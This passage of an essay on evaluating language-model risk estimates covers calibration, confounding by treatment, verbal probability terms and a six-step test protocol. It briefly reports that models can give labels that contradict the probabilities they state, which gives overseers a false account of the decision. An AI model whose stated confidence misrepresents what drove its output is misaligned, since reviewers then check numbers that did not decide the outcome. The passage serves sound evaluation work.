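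One remedy is to fit the model only to people who did not receive the intervention. This assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome, and it fails if nearly everyone at high risk received the intervention. The same problem affects any check of stated probabilities against hospital records. A prompt should therefore specify whether the requested risk is with or without treatment.

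A score can also reflect a related condition. In Lin's study, among participants below the depression threshold, those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were flagged more often than their depression scores would predict. Some of the configurations may have been measuring general distress.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that giving a model sound probabilities doesn't by itself ensure that it describes them accurately. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports that neither using larger models nor asking for an explanation reliably corrected the inflated meanings that models give to probability words. A hospital that wants to describe risk in words should choose them from a fixed table and show the probability as well.

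An accurate risk label can mislead people even when it doesn't come from a language model. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a conventional model that predicts deaths in neurological intensive care. Nearly 70% of the patients the model classified as high risk left hospital alive. A family that hears only "high risk" could easily assume that the patient will probably die.

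### A measurement or the model's own estimate

People who want to use these numbers can argue that they are useful even if the model didn't use them to choose its label. A blood test is useful if patients with a given result fall ill at a known rate, whatever produces the result. Similarly, if 30 of 100 local patients given a probability of 30% by the model had a heart attack, 30% is a good estimate for the next such patient from the same population. Language models often rank cases well without any training on the task, and in Lin's study 40 labelled cases were enough to correct much of the error in scale.

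The objection to using these probabilities is that people will take them to explain the model's labels. Suppose a lender's model labels one applicant "high risk" with a stated 8% probability of default and another "low risk" with 12%. If the lender rejects the first applicant and tells her that the model put her risk at 8%, it gives her a false explanation of the decision. A supervisor who reviewed only the probabilities would be checking numbers that did not determine who got a loan. RiskEval showed that models can act against a confidence they state in the same answer, and in Yamin and colleagues' tests, the diagnoses contained information that the stated probabilities left out. Validation on local outcomes can't answer this objection, because it doesn't check whether the probabilities agree with the labels.

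This objection seems right about how to present the number, but the number still has a use. A hospital can truthfully tell a patient that about 30 of every 100 earlier patients with the same score had a heart attack. It should not present the score as the reason for a "high risk" label unless it derived the label from the score.

The outcomes needed to validate a language model locally could also train an ordinary statistical model, which weakens the practical argument for local validation. In Lin's study, the share of positive screens estimated from 40 completed questionnaires alone had a 95% interval 27 percentage points wide, and adding the language models' ratings narrowed it only to 25 points. A language model should therefore have to outperform a simple alternative built from the same local data.

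### A test protocol

An evaluator can use six steps to test a model's probabilities, both as measurements and as a basis for its labels. Published studies at least partly support steps 1, 2, 5 and 6, while steps 3 and 4 are mainly inference.

1. **Fix the event and the costs.** Specify what counts as the event, by what date and with or without treatment, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Zhang and Coston's results support describing how decisions affect outcomes. The use of costs to set the threshold follows from decision theory.

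2. **Collect labels and numbers separately, with repeats.** Use separate conversations, the answer format that users will see and a few rewordings. With 200 cases and five repeats of each question, this takes 2,000 queries per wording. Han and colleagues' results support repetition. Lin found that configurations whose scores agreed across rewordings tended to have a higher AUC (correlation 0.71), while consistency among the eight symptom ratings was unrelated to AUC (0.02). That separate conversations reveal more contradictions is an inference.

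3. **Count inverted pairs against noise.** Average the repeats and compare the count with simulations of a model that has no real inversions. The studies of language models described here used other tests of agreement, so this step rests on the logic of thresholds rather than on published results for risk labels.

4. **Compute own-belief regret.** Use the costs from the first step. If regret is high but there are few inverted pairs, the model is probably applying the wrong threshold, and the user can derive labels from the numbers instead. If many inversions remain, the user should test whether the labels contain extra information before discarding them. RiskEval used a similar measure for decisions to answer or abstain, but its use for risk labels is an inference.

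5. **Check calibration and ranking on local outcomes, by subgroup.** The studies by Ren, Cruz and Lin all support this step. It needs more data than many users expect. To estimate a frequency near 30% with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 84 cases with that score, and the same number again in every subgroup. The cases used for recalibration must be different from those used for the check.

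6. **Repeat after every change of model, prompt, software or type of input.** Lin's results support this directly. When Lin applied corrections for average overestimation from the first interviews to the new ones, the median share of people flagged fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% had positive screens. Steps two to four need no outcomes, so an evaluator can rerun them on a fixed set of cases before a new version goes into use. The calibration check has to wait until the outcomes of new cases are known.
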